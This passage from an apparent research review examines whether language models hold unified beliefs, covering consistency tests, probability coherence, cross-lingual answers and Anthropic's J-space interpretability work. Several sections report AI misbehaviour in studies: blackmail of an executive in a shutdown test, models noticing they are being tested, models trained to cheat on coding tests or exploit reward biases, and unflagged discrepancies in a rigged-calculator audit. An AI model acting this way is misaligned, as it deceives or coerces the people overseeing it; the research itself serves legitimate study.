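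With α = 1, this removes the part of the stream that lies along *d*. The experiments also used α = 3, 5 and 10, which reverse that part and enlarge it. At α = 10, it is nine times its original size and strongly opposes the correct answer. The result reported for each layer is from the α that changed the answer's probability most.

The table shows how often the intervention turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. ProsQA consists of planning puzzles with invented words.

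| Task | Halfway through the layers | 75% | 86% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | 10% | 25% | 55% | 30% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the signal is causally relevant. The 55% is 11 of 20 puzzles, at the most effective of four strengths. Some of the outputs were gibberish. One repeated fragments of the answer word, and another had "wumpu" for "wumpus". Suppressing the direction for a word makes that word hard to write no matter when or how the model chose it, so these failures are weak evidence about whether it had already decided. An equally strong change along a random direction would show how much of the effect is general damage.

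Cutting the reasoning at a step where the reading had already stabilised gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting at a random step. But the reading tracks the probability of the correct answer, so this comparison, like the 90.66% figure, uses the answer key, and it favours points where the correct answer is already ahead. Replacing the text of the stable steps is a better test. It changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing other steps reduced accuracy by more. Much of what the models wrote after the reading had stabilised therefore seems to have had no effect on the answer.

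Neither of the other two studies reliably changed the final answer by altering activations. Zhang and colleagues could shift δ slightly, but this seldom changed the model's written verdict. In an exploratory test on the logic puzzles, Han and colleagues took the activations from just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate and replaced them with activations from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they changed nothing. In these puzzles, the candidate that a probe could easily read had almost no influence on the model's conclusion.

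## Consistency tests of whether one belief predicts many answers

If a model's answers to related questions all come from one belief, an observer should be able to infer that belief from some of the answers and use it to predict the rest. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models for this, and their results are the strongest behavioural evidence that capable models have something like unified beliefs. Other recent studies found that models' probabilities often break basic rules of consistency, and that some models answer differently in different languages. These findings are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's because the studies tested different things.

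### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains. The medical cases were patients from a US health survey, and the unknown was whether each had chronic kidney disease. The Werewolf cases came from games in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. In the third domain, the model had to predict which of two versions of a survey experiment would get the higher average response.

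Each model answered 16 questions about every case. Three asked how likely the unknown was, as a number, a range or a verbal rating. The other 13 asked it to choose between two options, such as whether or not to screen the patient. Twelve of these also told the model how to decide and came in matched sets of three. The table shows one set, where *p* is the probability of disease.

| Framing | Instruction | Why the cut-off is 20% |
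|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability is at least 20% | The instruction gives it |
| Bet | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not | The expected gain, 4*p* − (1 − *p*), is positive when *p* is above 1/5 |
| Costs | A missed case costs four times as much as a false alarm | The expected cost of not screening, 4*p*, exceeds that of screening, 1 − *p*, when *p* is above 1/5 |

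Someone who only cares about the expected result should therefore say yes to all three or no to all three.

Smolin and Wilder's statistical model gives each case one hidden number, *z*, which stands for the language model's degree of belief. For each decision question, it assumes that

logit Pr(yes) = *a* + *b* × logit(*z*)

In this formula, logit(*x*) means the log-odds, log[*x*/(1 − *x*)], rather than a token's raw score. Each question has its own constants *a* and *b*, which stay the same for every case. Because *b* must be positive, a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. The chance of a yes is one half when logit(*z*) = −*a*/*b*, which gives the cut-off the language model actually uses. To fix the scale of *z*, they assume that the model's stated probability equals *z* on average.

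Suppose, using made-up numbers, that *a* = 5.55 and *b* = 4 for screening questions, which puts the cut-off at 20%. The model then recommends screening 90% of the time for a patient with *z* = 0.3 and 4% of the time for a patient with *z* = 0.1. Suppose also that *a* is only 1.62 for bets, which raises the cut-off to 40%. The model would then accept a bet on the first patient only 15% of the time. It would usually recommend screening this patient and decline an equivalent bet, even though both answers come from the same belief.

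### How well one number predicts the rest

The researchers fitted the constants on some of the cases and tested the predictions on about 100 others in each domain. They inferred *z* from the three likelihood questions to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5.

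The most capable models scored 0.8–0.95, and the predictions explained 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not detectably improve the results. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other available answers combined.

A formula fitted separately to each question could be learning that question's quirks, so Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two framings and two domains and tested it on the third framing and third domain. Its predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but lost much more accuracy for less capable ones.

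The weaker models' cut-offs were often far from the instructed ones and differed between equivalent framings. These models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same action in another framing. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested. A skewed cut-off might also reflect what a model prefers rather than what it believes. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to revert to their own preferences when a user specifies different ones.

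### Other ways to get the same pattern

The cases could produce much of this consistency. All the medical prompts about one patient contain the same profile, and a 70-year-old with diabetes has a higher risk of kidney disease whichever question the model answers. Sixteen unconnected mechanisms, each making a sensible estimate of the risk, would give answers that one number predicts well. A useful control would predict one model's decisions from another model's stated probabilities. If that worked equally well, *z* would mostly reflect the patient's profile.

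Competing pathways can also produce a single number that predicts many answers. In the invented example of Warsaw and London, Warsaw leads by 3 in one pathway and London leads by 3.5 in the context pathway, so London leads by 0.5 on every question that depends on the total. The single number fails only if different questions weight the pathways differently. Suppose that in a second case Warsaw leads by 1 and London by 1.5, so London's overall lead is again 0.5. If a betting prompt scales the context pathway by 0.8, London trails by 0.2 in the first case but still leads by 0.2 in the second. Both cases started with the same total, so the total alone could not have predicted both answers, and adding a second number should help.

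Smolin and Wilder found that a second number didn't help explain the model's decisions, which is some evidence that their prompts didn't reweight pathways in this way. However, they didn't choose cases where a model's memory conflicts with its context. Pathways that respond to the same risk factors would usually strengthen and weaken together, so a second number would help little even if the prompts did reweight them. The study also covers only one-off decisions about a single yes-or-no unknown, so it doesn't test whether a belief about Poland's capital would carry over to choosing a flight.

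### Decisions that reveal more than the stated probability

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which Wilder also co-wrote, had less favourable results. It tested whether a model's stated probability includes all the information it has that is relevant to its decision. If it does, an observer who knows the stated probability should not be able to predict any better whether a patient is ill by also seeing the decision. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, then diagnoses it in half of them. If 40% of the patients it diagnosed are ill and only 20% of the others are, its decisions contain information that the stated 30% left out.

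Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities and diagnoses in separate conversations. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two reasoning settings on four medical tasks, and all 16 combinations of model setting and task failed the consistency test. To see how much information the stated probabilities left out, they used them to predict each patient's true condition, with and without the model's diagnosis. Including the diagnosis reduced the prediction error by an average of 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama. They describe the gaps as small for the strongest models, which is fair on average, but on heart disease the reduction was 10% for GPT-5 at high reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek-R1.

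A model with only one belief could still produce these failures. A model whose internal estimate is 34% might round it to 30% when asked, or its reports might vary by chance from one run to the next. A decision based on the internal estimate would then reflect information missing from the report. Smolin and Wilder allow for this by treating the stated probability as one noisy answer among 16. They ran a related test using the inferred *z*, and violations averaged below 5% for highly capable models. That test uses a different measure, and it is easier to pass because *z* is inferred partly from the decisions themselves.

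### Probabilities that break the rules

A model can be perfectly predictable and still have incoherent probabilities. Suppose a model believes an event is 55% likely but overstates every probability by 15 points. It reports 70% for the event and 60% for its opposite, and an observer who knew this could predict both reports exactly. But the reports add up to 130%. Someone betting at those odds would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Only one ticket would pay out, so they would lose 30 cents either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one can be made exactly when the probabilities break the axioms of probability.

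Obeying the axioms is therefore a stricter test of a model's numbers than being predictable, but it doesn't test actions. A model that answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would pass the check on opposites, but its answers wouldn't help predict what it would do. Yamin and colleagues asked models for a patient's overall risk, then for the risk given each possible value of a further detail, such as a symptom, and the probability of each value. The overall risk should equal the average of the risks for each value, weighted by those probabilities. Models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on this test.

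Simple negation causes large failures in some models. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text, such as "contradiction" for a pair of sentences, and separately whether it did not apply. They turned off written reasoning and used the probability of the first token of the reply. The model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 cases. On average, the sum of the two probabilities differed from one by 0.29.

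When the researchers instead asked Qwen to write down its probabilities, the average miss fell to 0.12, and the error changed from too little probability on "yes" to too much. The questions and the weights were the same, so much of the incoherence must come from how the model turns whatever it holds internally into an answer. Qwen3-0.6B's constant lean towards YES on logic problems was a similar fault.

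The axioms also govern how probabilities should change with new evidence. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to use evidence and measured how far each departed from Bayes' rule. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned heuristic. The heuristic often did better on the task than exact Bayesian updating, which the researchers take as a sign that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. So a model can depart from Bayes' rule and still be accurate, and an observer might still predict its decisions well.

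*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) avoided the problem of wrong starting assumptions by inventing proteins and laboratory tests and giving the models all the relevant probabilities. Without written reasoning, newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, their probabilities almost exactly matched the correct ones, as long as the problem had an exact solution. On a harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but made up the results. It did much better once it could run code. Much of the models' failure to obey Bayes' rule here came from calculation errors, which is little evidence about whether a model has one belief or several.

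### The same model with different beliefs

To test whether a belief belongs to the model or to an instance, Smolin and Wilder ran a branching experiment on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the unknown was, without having to give a number. The researchers then continued each piece five times and asked for a probability, which gave 25 answers per case.

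About half of the variation among the answers to one case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. Two instances with the same weights and the same patient can therefore reach different estimates because they happened to write different arguments. Smolin and Wilder also asked all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed different reasoning about the same case still predicted one another to some extent, but generally less well than answers that followed the same reasoning. Part of what *z* measures seems to come from the weights and the case, and part from text the instance has written.

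The gap between the model and the instance is larger in tests of the probability axioms. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers allowed a Dutch book. A model would violate the rules if, for example, it gave a film a better chance of scoring at least 95% with critics than of scoring at least 90%. When each question came in a separate conversation, the models violated the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in three of 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30.

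Filbry and colleagues suggest that separate conversations lack a persistent common representation. That may be right, but a model with its earlier answers in context can also make the next one consistent with them by simple arithmetic, without having a settled view about the film. Counting violations is also a crude measure, because in principle even a small discrepancy caused by random sampling allows a Dutch book.

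A model can also be unstable within a single conversation. In *From Drift to Coherence*, a model answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers in the context. The probabilities it assigned to the options drifted in the early rounds, although only its own replies had been added to the conversation.

### The same question in different languages

Translation changes the words of a question but not the relevant facts, so it is a demanding test of whether one belief determines a model's answers. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,500 claims in eight languages. All the models judged the claims better in English. A three-billion-parameter Llama model had the largest gap. Given random pairs of one true and one false claim, it scored the true claim higher in 86% of pairs in English and 52% in Arabic, where guessing would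 give 50%.

A probe on the same model's activations could rank 87% of the pairs correctly in Arabic, so the activations contained the information. To make the model use it, Ahmad and colleagues worked out from 750 claims in both languages how to rotate and shift the Arabic activations to line up with the English ones. They applied this correction at up to three layers, without changing the weights, and tested it on the other 750 claims. The model's own output then ranked 84% of the pairs correctly.

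Rotating and shifting activations adds no information about whether a particular claim is true, so Llama's poor Arabic answers came mostly from failing to express what it had encoded. Across all eight models, the researchers attribute slightly more than half of the gap to weaker encoding outside English and the rest to failure to express encoded information.

Some apparent disagreement between a model's answers in different languages arises because languages differ in what "yes" means after a negative question. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, collected 1.1 million replies from eight models to questions about moral stories in six languages. After a plain question such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", the opening yes or no conflicted with the rest of the reply in 3% of cases. After a negative question such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", it conflicted in 31% of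 cases if "yes" was always read as meaning that Finn did wrong. A researcher who counted only the first word would therefore find many changes of judgment that hadn't happened.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the judgments depended on the model or only on the stories. All the models condemn the same obvious wrongs, so even different models' raw scores are similar. One model's judgments in two languages had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for two different models using the same language. The researchers therefore subtracted the average judgment of each story in each language and compared what was left. For 39 of the 48 combinations of model and language, the closest match was the same model in another language, against about five expected by chance. So a model's particular moral leanings tend to stay similar across languages. The result was weaker when the models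 replied in free sentences, with 15 matches out of 48, possibly because those replies gave coarser scores.

Models vary widely in how consistently they answer political questions across languages. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked models to vote on 48 Swiss referenda, using the government's official texts in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four languages on 98% of the referenda, while Mistral Large did so on only 50%. When GPT-5.4 voted in German, it also matched the real result in 47 of the 48. The referenda were held between 2021 and 2026, so it may have memorized some of the results, which would make its consistency weaker evidence of unified political beliefs.

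A model can also give different answers in two languages when both answers are true. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, repeatedly asked four models about the same facts in six languages. The mix of answers varied most for people's occupations and cities of origin, and least for capitals. For someone with two professions, either is a correct answer. When Manev told Gemma 3 12B, in English, to answer from the perspective of a German or Bulgarian speaker, its answers moved towards those it gave in that language. The model evidently had access to both sets of answers, and the language of the prompt affected which it tended to give.

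### Coherence and capability

More capable models are generally more consistent. Smolin and Wilder's results follow this trend, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports it in a 2025 comparison of five model families before any chat training. In *BayesBench*, however, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found that models with more parameters, up to 70 billion, were better at accumulating evidence about a hidden pattern but not reliably better at using it to predict an outcome.

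Greater consistency may also be a by-product of greater accuracy. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model that is always right must be consistent, because its answers all match the facts. Two separate stores of knowledge would therefore agree more as both improved. True statements can hide differences for the same reason. In *SWORD* (2026), changing true statements to make them false revealed inconsistencies between languages that did not appear with the originals, although Gemini 2.5 Flash remained stable.

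*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* compares consistency separately for questions that a model gets right in both languages, in one, or in neither. The questions it gets wrong in both are the most informative about whether its beliefs are unified. A question usually has many possible wrong answers, so a model that repeatedly makes the same unusual mistake in English and Korean is probably drawing on the same internal state, unless its training text contained that mistake in both languages.

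## Evidence of a shared internal workspace

Consistent answers can come from one shared internal state or from separate mechanisms that happen to agree. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a shared state directly, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found a small set of internal representations that the model can report, reason with and use for many tasks, while most of its processing happens outside that set.

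The "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory. It holds that specialised brain processes work mostly separately and unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. A similar arrangement in a language model could support unified beliefs. If every part of the model that uses Poland's capital read it from one shared representation, changing that representation would change all the answers that depend on it.

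### The Jacobian lens

The researchers, who work at Anthropic, wanted to find representations that the model could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so. Their method is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, named after a mathematical table of rates of change. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a passage of text and choose a layer ℓ and a token position *t*.
2. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in the residual stream there would change each number in the final layer, both at that position and at every later one.
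3. Average these rates of change over many positions and 1,000 passages. The result is one table, *J*ℓ, for each layer.
4. To read a new activation, multiply it by *J*ℓ, then apply the model's usual rescaling and output weights.

In symbols:

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), over passages and positions with *t*′ ≥ *t*

logits from the lens = *W* · LayerNorm(*J*ℓ*h*ℓ)

The output is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later. In any one passage, an activation might make a word more likely for reasons specific to that passage. Averaging across passages removes most of these effects and leaves the general tendency.

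The logit lens is the special case in which *J*ℓ leaves its input unchanged. It works well in late layers but often fails in earlier ones, whose format differs more from the final layer's. On a prompt that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but in earlier layers it showed fragments such as "vah".

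### The J-space

At each layer, the lens defines a direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary, called a J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by adding positive multiples of a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25. The limit is necessary because there are more vectors than dimensions in the stream, so enough of them could reconstruct almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the exact limit is somewhat arbitrary.

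The J-space part of an activation accounted for at most 10% of its variance. It behaved like a workspace only in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. In earlier layers the readings were mostly noise, and in later layers they mostly predicted the next token.

Within those layers, the MLPs amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Some attention heads also seemed to specialise in carrying J-space content between positions. When the researchers ablated the top 1% of these heads, the rate at which Claude could report an inserted concept fell from 54% to 9%. The same ablation changed Claude's next-token prediction at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% for ablating random heads.

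### Reporting and reasoning

When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens just before Claude gave that answer. They then measured how strongly the activation pointed along the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" and exchanged the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. After this swap, Claude answered "Rugby" instead.

The same method worked on steps that Claude never wrote down. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" as an intermediate step. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer to "6". On 50 questions with an unwritten step like this, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

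The "spider" vector might already contain part of the vector for "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly. If so, swapping the animal should work at the same depth as swapping the number. In successful trials, the animal swap typically took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports reproducing the core findings in Qwen 3.6 27B in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). However, the two swaps were about equally effective on some of his prompts, so this check may not work in every case.

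The J-lens selects vectors for their effects on words, so their effect on the model's output is unsurprising. To test whether these vectors matter more than other activity representing the same concept, the researchers derived each concept's activity without using the lens. They split it into a part inside the J-space and the rest, then swapped each part separately. In the reporting test, they adjusted the swaps to be equally strong.

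| What the researchers swapped | New concept among Claude's top five words when naming its choice | Answer to a two-step question changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The concept's activity inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept's activity | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the relevant J-space activity held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the reporting test and 10–15% in the reasoning test, but it produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that activity outside the J-space affected the answers mostly by changing what later layers wrote into the J-space.

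A short calculation can happen partly inside the J-space and partly outside it. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude computes 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 21 with 63 in the J-space made Claude answer 133 (63 × 2 + 7), and replacing 42 with 63 made it answer 70 (63 + 7). But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so Claude seems to do the first addition outside the J-space.

### Holding a concept in mind

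Claude can also bring concepts into the J-space when asked. When it copied a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, the J-lens showed "orange". When it worked out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven", neither of which appeared in the copied text.

This control is weaker than those examples suggest. Mentioning a fruit or a sum in the prompt put it in the J-space on most trials, and telling Claude to concentrate on it added only a little. Telling Claude not to think about something barely reduced its presence below the level produced by mentioning it. Telling Claude that the concept was irrelevant to the task reduced its presence much more.

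Another experiment shows that a word in the J-space doesn't necessarily reflect what the model believes. The researchers showed Claude some JavaScript and asked it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" became much more prominent in the J-space, but a probe of the activity outside the J-space barely moved towards Python. The same probe moved strongly when Claude read real Python. So Claude could represent "Python" in the J-space with little change in how the rest of its activity represented the code.

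### One representation, several answers

Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment that used four questions about France. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space, Claude gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan. Anthropic concludes that all four answers draw on the same representation, because if each used a separate copy, editing one copy would have changed only one answer.

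The swap result is good evidence of a shared format, but weaker evidence of a single stored state. The researchers made the swap at every position and across a band of layers, so it could have changed several copies at once if they all used the same vector.

The swap's success also varied widely by subject. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, it produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of the 48 with numbers. Failures were more common when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors for number words don't match how it represents them.

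The swap also changes which country the model represents, not what it believes about that country. To test a belief, researchers would need to keep the country as France but make the model represent its capital as Lyon, then ask where the French president's official residence is, which none of these experiments does.

### What Claude can do without the workspace

The J-space supplies a piece of information for some tasks but not others. Claude read a passage in Spanish and received one of several tasks, while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space at the words of the question. Claude said the passage was in French when asked to identify its language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern was similar across eight passages.

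After the swap, no single state determined all of Claude's responses about the language. But the swap caused this disagreement, and in the unmodified model all the responses agreed. The swap also left the passage unchanged, so Claude could still infer the language from the Spanish words when continuing it.

Claude's handling of line lengths gives further evidence of a separate route. When Claude continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke them at about the right point, but the number of characters did not appear in the J-lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the number appeared and Claude answered "46". When they then replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties in the J-space, Claude answered "65", but the same change had no effect on where it broke lines. Claude evidently had the information in both cases, but used the J-space for it only when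 asked for the length.

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space more broadly. At each token, they removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors across a range of layers, except those for words that Claude was likely to say next. Claude still wrote fluently. Even with the widest range of layers suppressed, its scores barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy on two-step reasoning fell from near perfect to near zero.

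The effect on factual recall was mixed. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that survive, and the results on multiple-choice questions support this. But on TriviaQA, where the model has to supply the answer itself, Claude scored well below an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Choosing an answer from a list seems to depend less on the J-space than producing one. Claude also got much worse at summarisation, translation and writing sonnets.

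Suppressing the J-space reduced Claude's performance on mathematics problems much less when Claude could write out its reasoning. The researchers suggest that the written steps hold intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold. Text in the context can therefore also serve as a shared store for later steps.

### From representations to conduct

The J-space belongs to the underlying model, since it is present before developers train the model to act as an assistant. This later training changes some of its contents to reflect the assistant persona. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain has gone. While processing this prompt, the assistant version had "unsafe" and "dangerous" in its J-space, whereas the earlier version had words such as "pain" and "feels". Both versions respond with similar concern in comparable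 cases, but the assistant version starts to represent that reaction sooner.

Representations in the J-space can affect behavior as well as factual answers. In a blackmail test, Claude acts as an email assistant and discovers that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and its J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the vectors for these and related words changed both what Claude said about the situation and what it did. It described the scenario as a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

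Two models deliberately trained to have flaws also showed signs of them during unrelated tasks. One had learned to cheat on programming tests, and words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared in its J-space when it began an ordinary coding task. The other secretly tried to satisfy the biases of the automated systems that score a model's answers in training, and "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even when a user asked for a simple multiplication.

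If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then training it to say different things should also change its silent reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" Another copy of Haiku, prompted with principles from Anthropic's written guidelines for Claude, wrote example answers. The researchers then trained Haiku to produce these answers without the principles in its prompt. They did not train it on how to act in the tasks themselves.

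They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and Haiku had to continue from there by writing a progress report. In the other, Haiku had a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive the user. The researchers also removed the vectors for ethical words that had become more active after the training. Higher scores in the table mean more dishonesty.

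| Test | Before training | After training | Before, with the ethical vectors removed | After, with them removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the vectors eliminated most of the improvement. The result on the second test is less clear because removing them also made the original model more deceptive. The gap between the original and trained models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement on that test may not depend on the vectors.

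The training gives some evidence that one set of representations affects both what a model would say on reflection and how it behaves unprompted. But both tests measured what Haiku wrote to a user, so they don't show that the training would stop it from inventing the bug. Training on thousands of thoughtful answers about honesty might also make a model more honest in general, so a useful control would attach the same reflections to unrelated tasks.

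### How far the comparison with the brain goes

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two cognitive neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain, give the comparison its strongest endorsement. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They say a conscious machine must make information available throughout the system and be able to monitor itself. They see clear evidence of the first in Claude and preliminary signs of the second. They discussed drafts with the Anthropic team, which ran some of the published experiments in response to their suggestions.

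The paper also describes major differences between language models and human brains. Loops between brain regions can sustain a thought, while a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. Claude also has no body, and conversations don't change its weights. The J-space seemed to hold more than human working memory, but this depends on how its contents are counted. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active together, many of them for related words. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across all the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer.

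Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude reproduces the architecture the theory attributes to the brain, and they take no position on whether it has subjective experience. They describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "blackmail" may appear as "black". It also lists concepts without showing how the model connects them. A reading that included "Poland", "capital", "Warsaw" and "London" would not show which city the model connects with "capital".

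It is unclear whether the J-space is unified. In the *External commentary*, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, distinguish a "privileged set" of accessible representations from a "privileged stream", in which shared mechanisms unite them. They find strong evidence for a set but inconclusive evidence for a stream. For example, the representations used for arithmetic and those used for creative writing might each be easy to report and widely used but have little influence on each other. The lens would find both because both affect future words.

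This distinction matters for unified belief because representations in a common format could still contain conflicting information, with different parts of the model reading different representations. Dehaene and Naccache raise the related question of whether a suitably divided model could have two J-spaces that sometimes disagree, like the hemispheres of a split-brain patient.

### Whether the workspace settles conflicts

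None of these experiments shows the J-space settling a knowledge conflict. To test whether it does, researchers could use the prompt that falsely places Poland's capital in London and look for both London and Warsaw in the J-space. They would then need to show that changing the balance between the two changes the answer and its consequences. The attention heads that suppress copying in GPT-2 show that a model can also settle a conflict through more specific mechanisms.

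The closest experiment on competing interpretations made a word ambiguous by replacing a country's name in a sentence with a mathematical mixture of two countries' names. In early layers, the model's activity reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it tended to settle on one country or the other. This switch was slightly sharper and earlier in the J-space, but it also happened outside it, so the result doesn't show that the J-space caused the switch. The experiment also tested how the model resolves the meaning of one word, rather than how it decides between two claims.

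In another experiment, the J-space helped Claude hold back an answer. Claude read a sentence that described a trip to Paris without naming France, and had to name a country the sentence was *not* describing. Removing the "France" vector in the earlier workspace layers made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake, but barely affected its ability to name France when asked to. Claude seems to use this representation to suppress the obvious answer, although the two answers came from different instructions rather than conflicting information.

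In one audit, a rigged calculator gave Claude Opus 4.6 the answer 492 when the correct answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. In a case of this kind, "secret" appeared in the J-lens immediately after the wrong result. However, the researchers only read the J-space and did not alter it to see whether Claude would accept the calculator's answer.

A conflict can also appear in the J-space without affecting which option Claude argues for. The researchers asked Claude to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and lower food prices, then wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the option it had previously rejected. "BUT" became prominent in the J-lens right after the choice, much more than when the reply began with Claude's preferred option. Claude still argued for the option it had rejected in 88% of cases.

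## Whether a system of competing pathways can have beliefs

The experiments show much about how a model's parts combine, but not how far those parts must agree before the model counts as believing anything. Competing pathways are a serious obstacle to belief on some accounts of what belief is, and irrelevant on others.

Claude 3.5 Haiku judges whether bananas are yellow using attention heads that respond to a match or mismatch between colour and fruit, with no clear sign that it recalls the colour first. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory. The prompts state a falsehood, such as that according to the BBC, France's capital is New York, and then ask for the fact. The model reasons in writing before it answers.

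To measure how strongly each answer figured in the reasoning, the researchers copied internal states from many layers and positions into separate runs, where a short prompt made the model describe whatever the state contained. They then calculated

*D* = (share of states that yield "Paris") − (share of states that yield "New York")

A positive *D* favours the true answer. The table gives the median over 300 factual questions.

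| What the prompt contains besides the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
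| The false claim, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call the two representations competing beliefs. Whether either deserves the name depends on what a belief is.

### A book whose pages disagree

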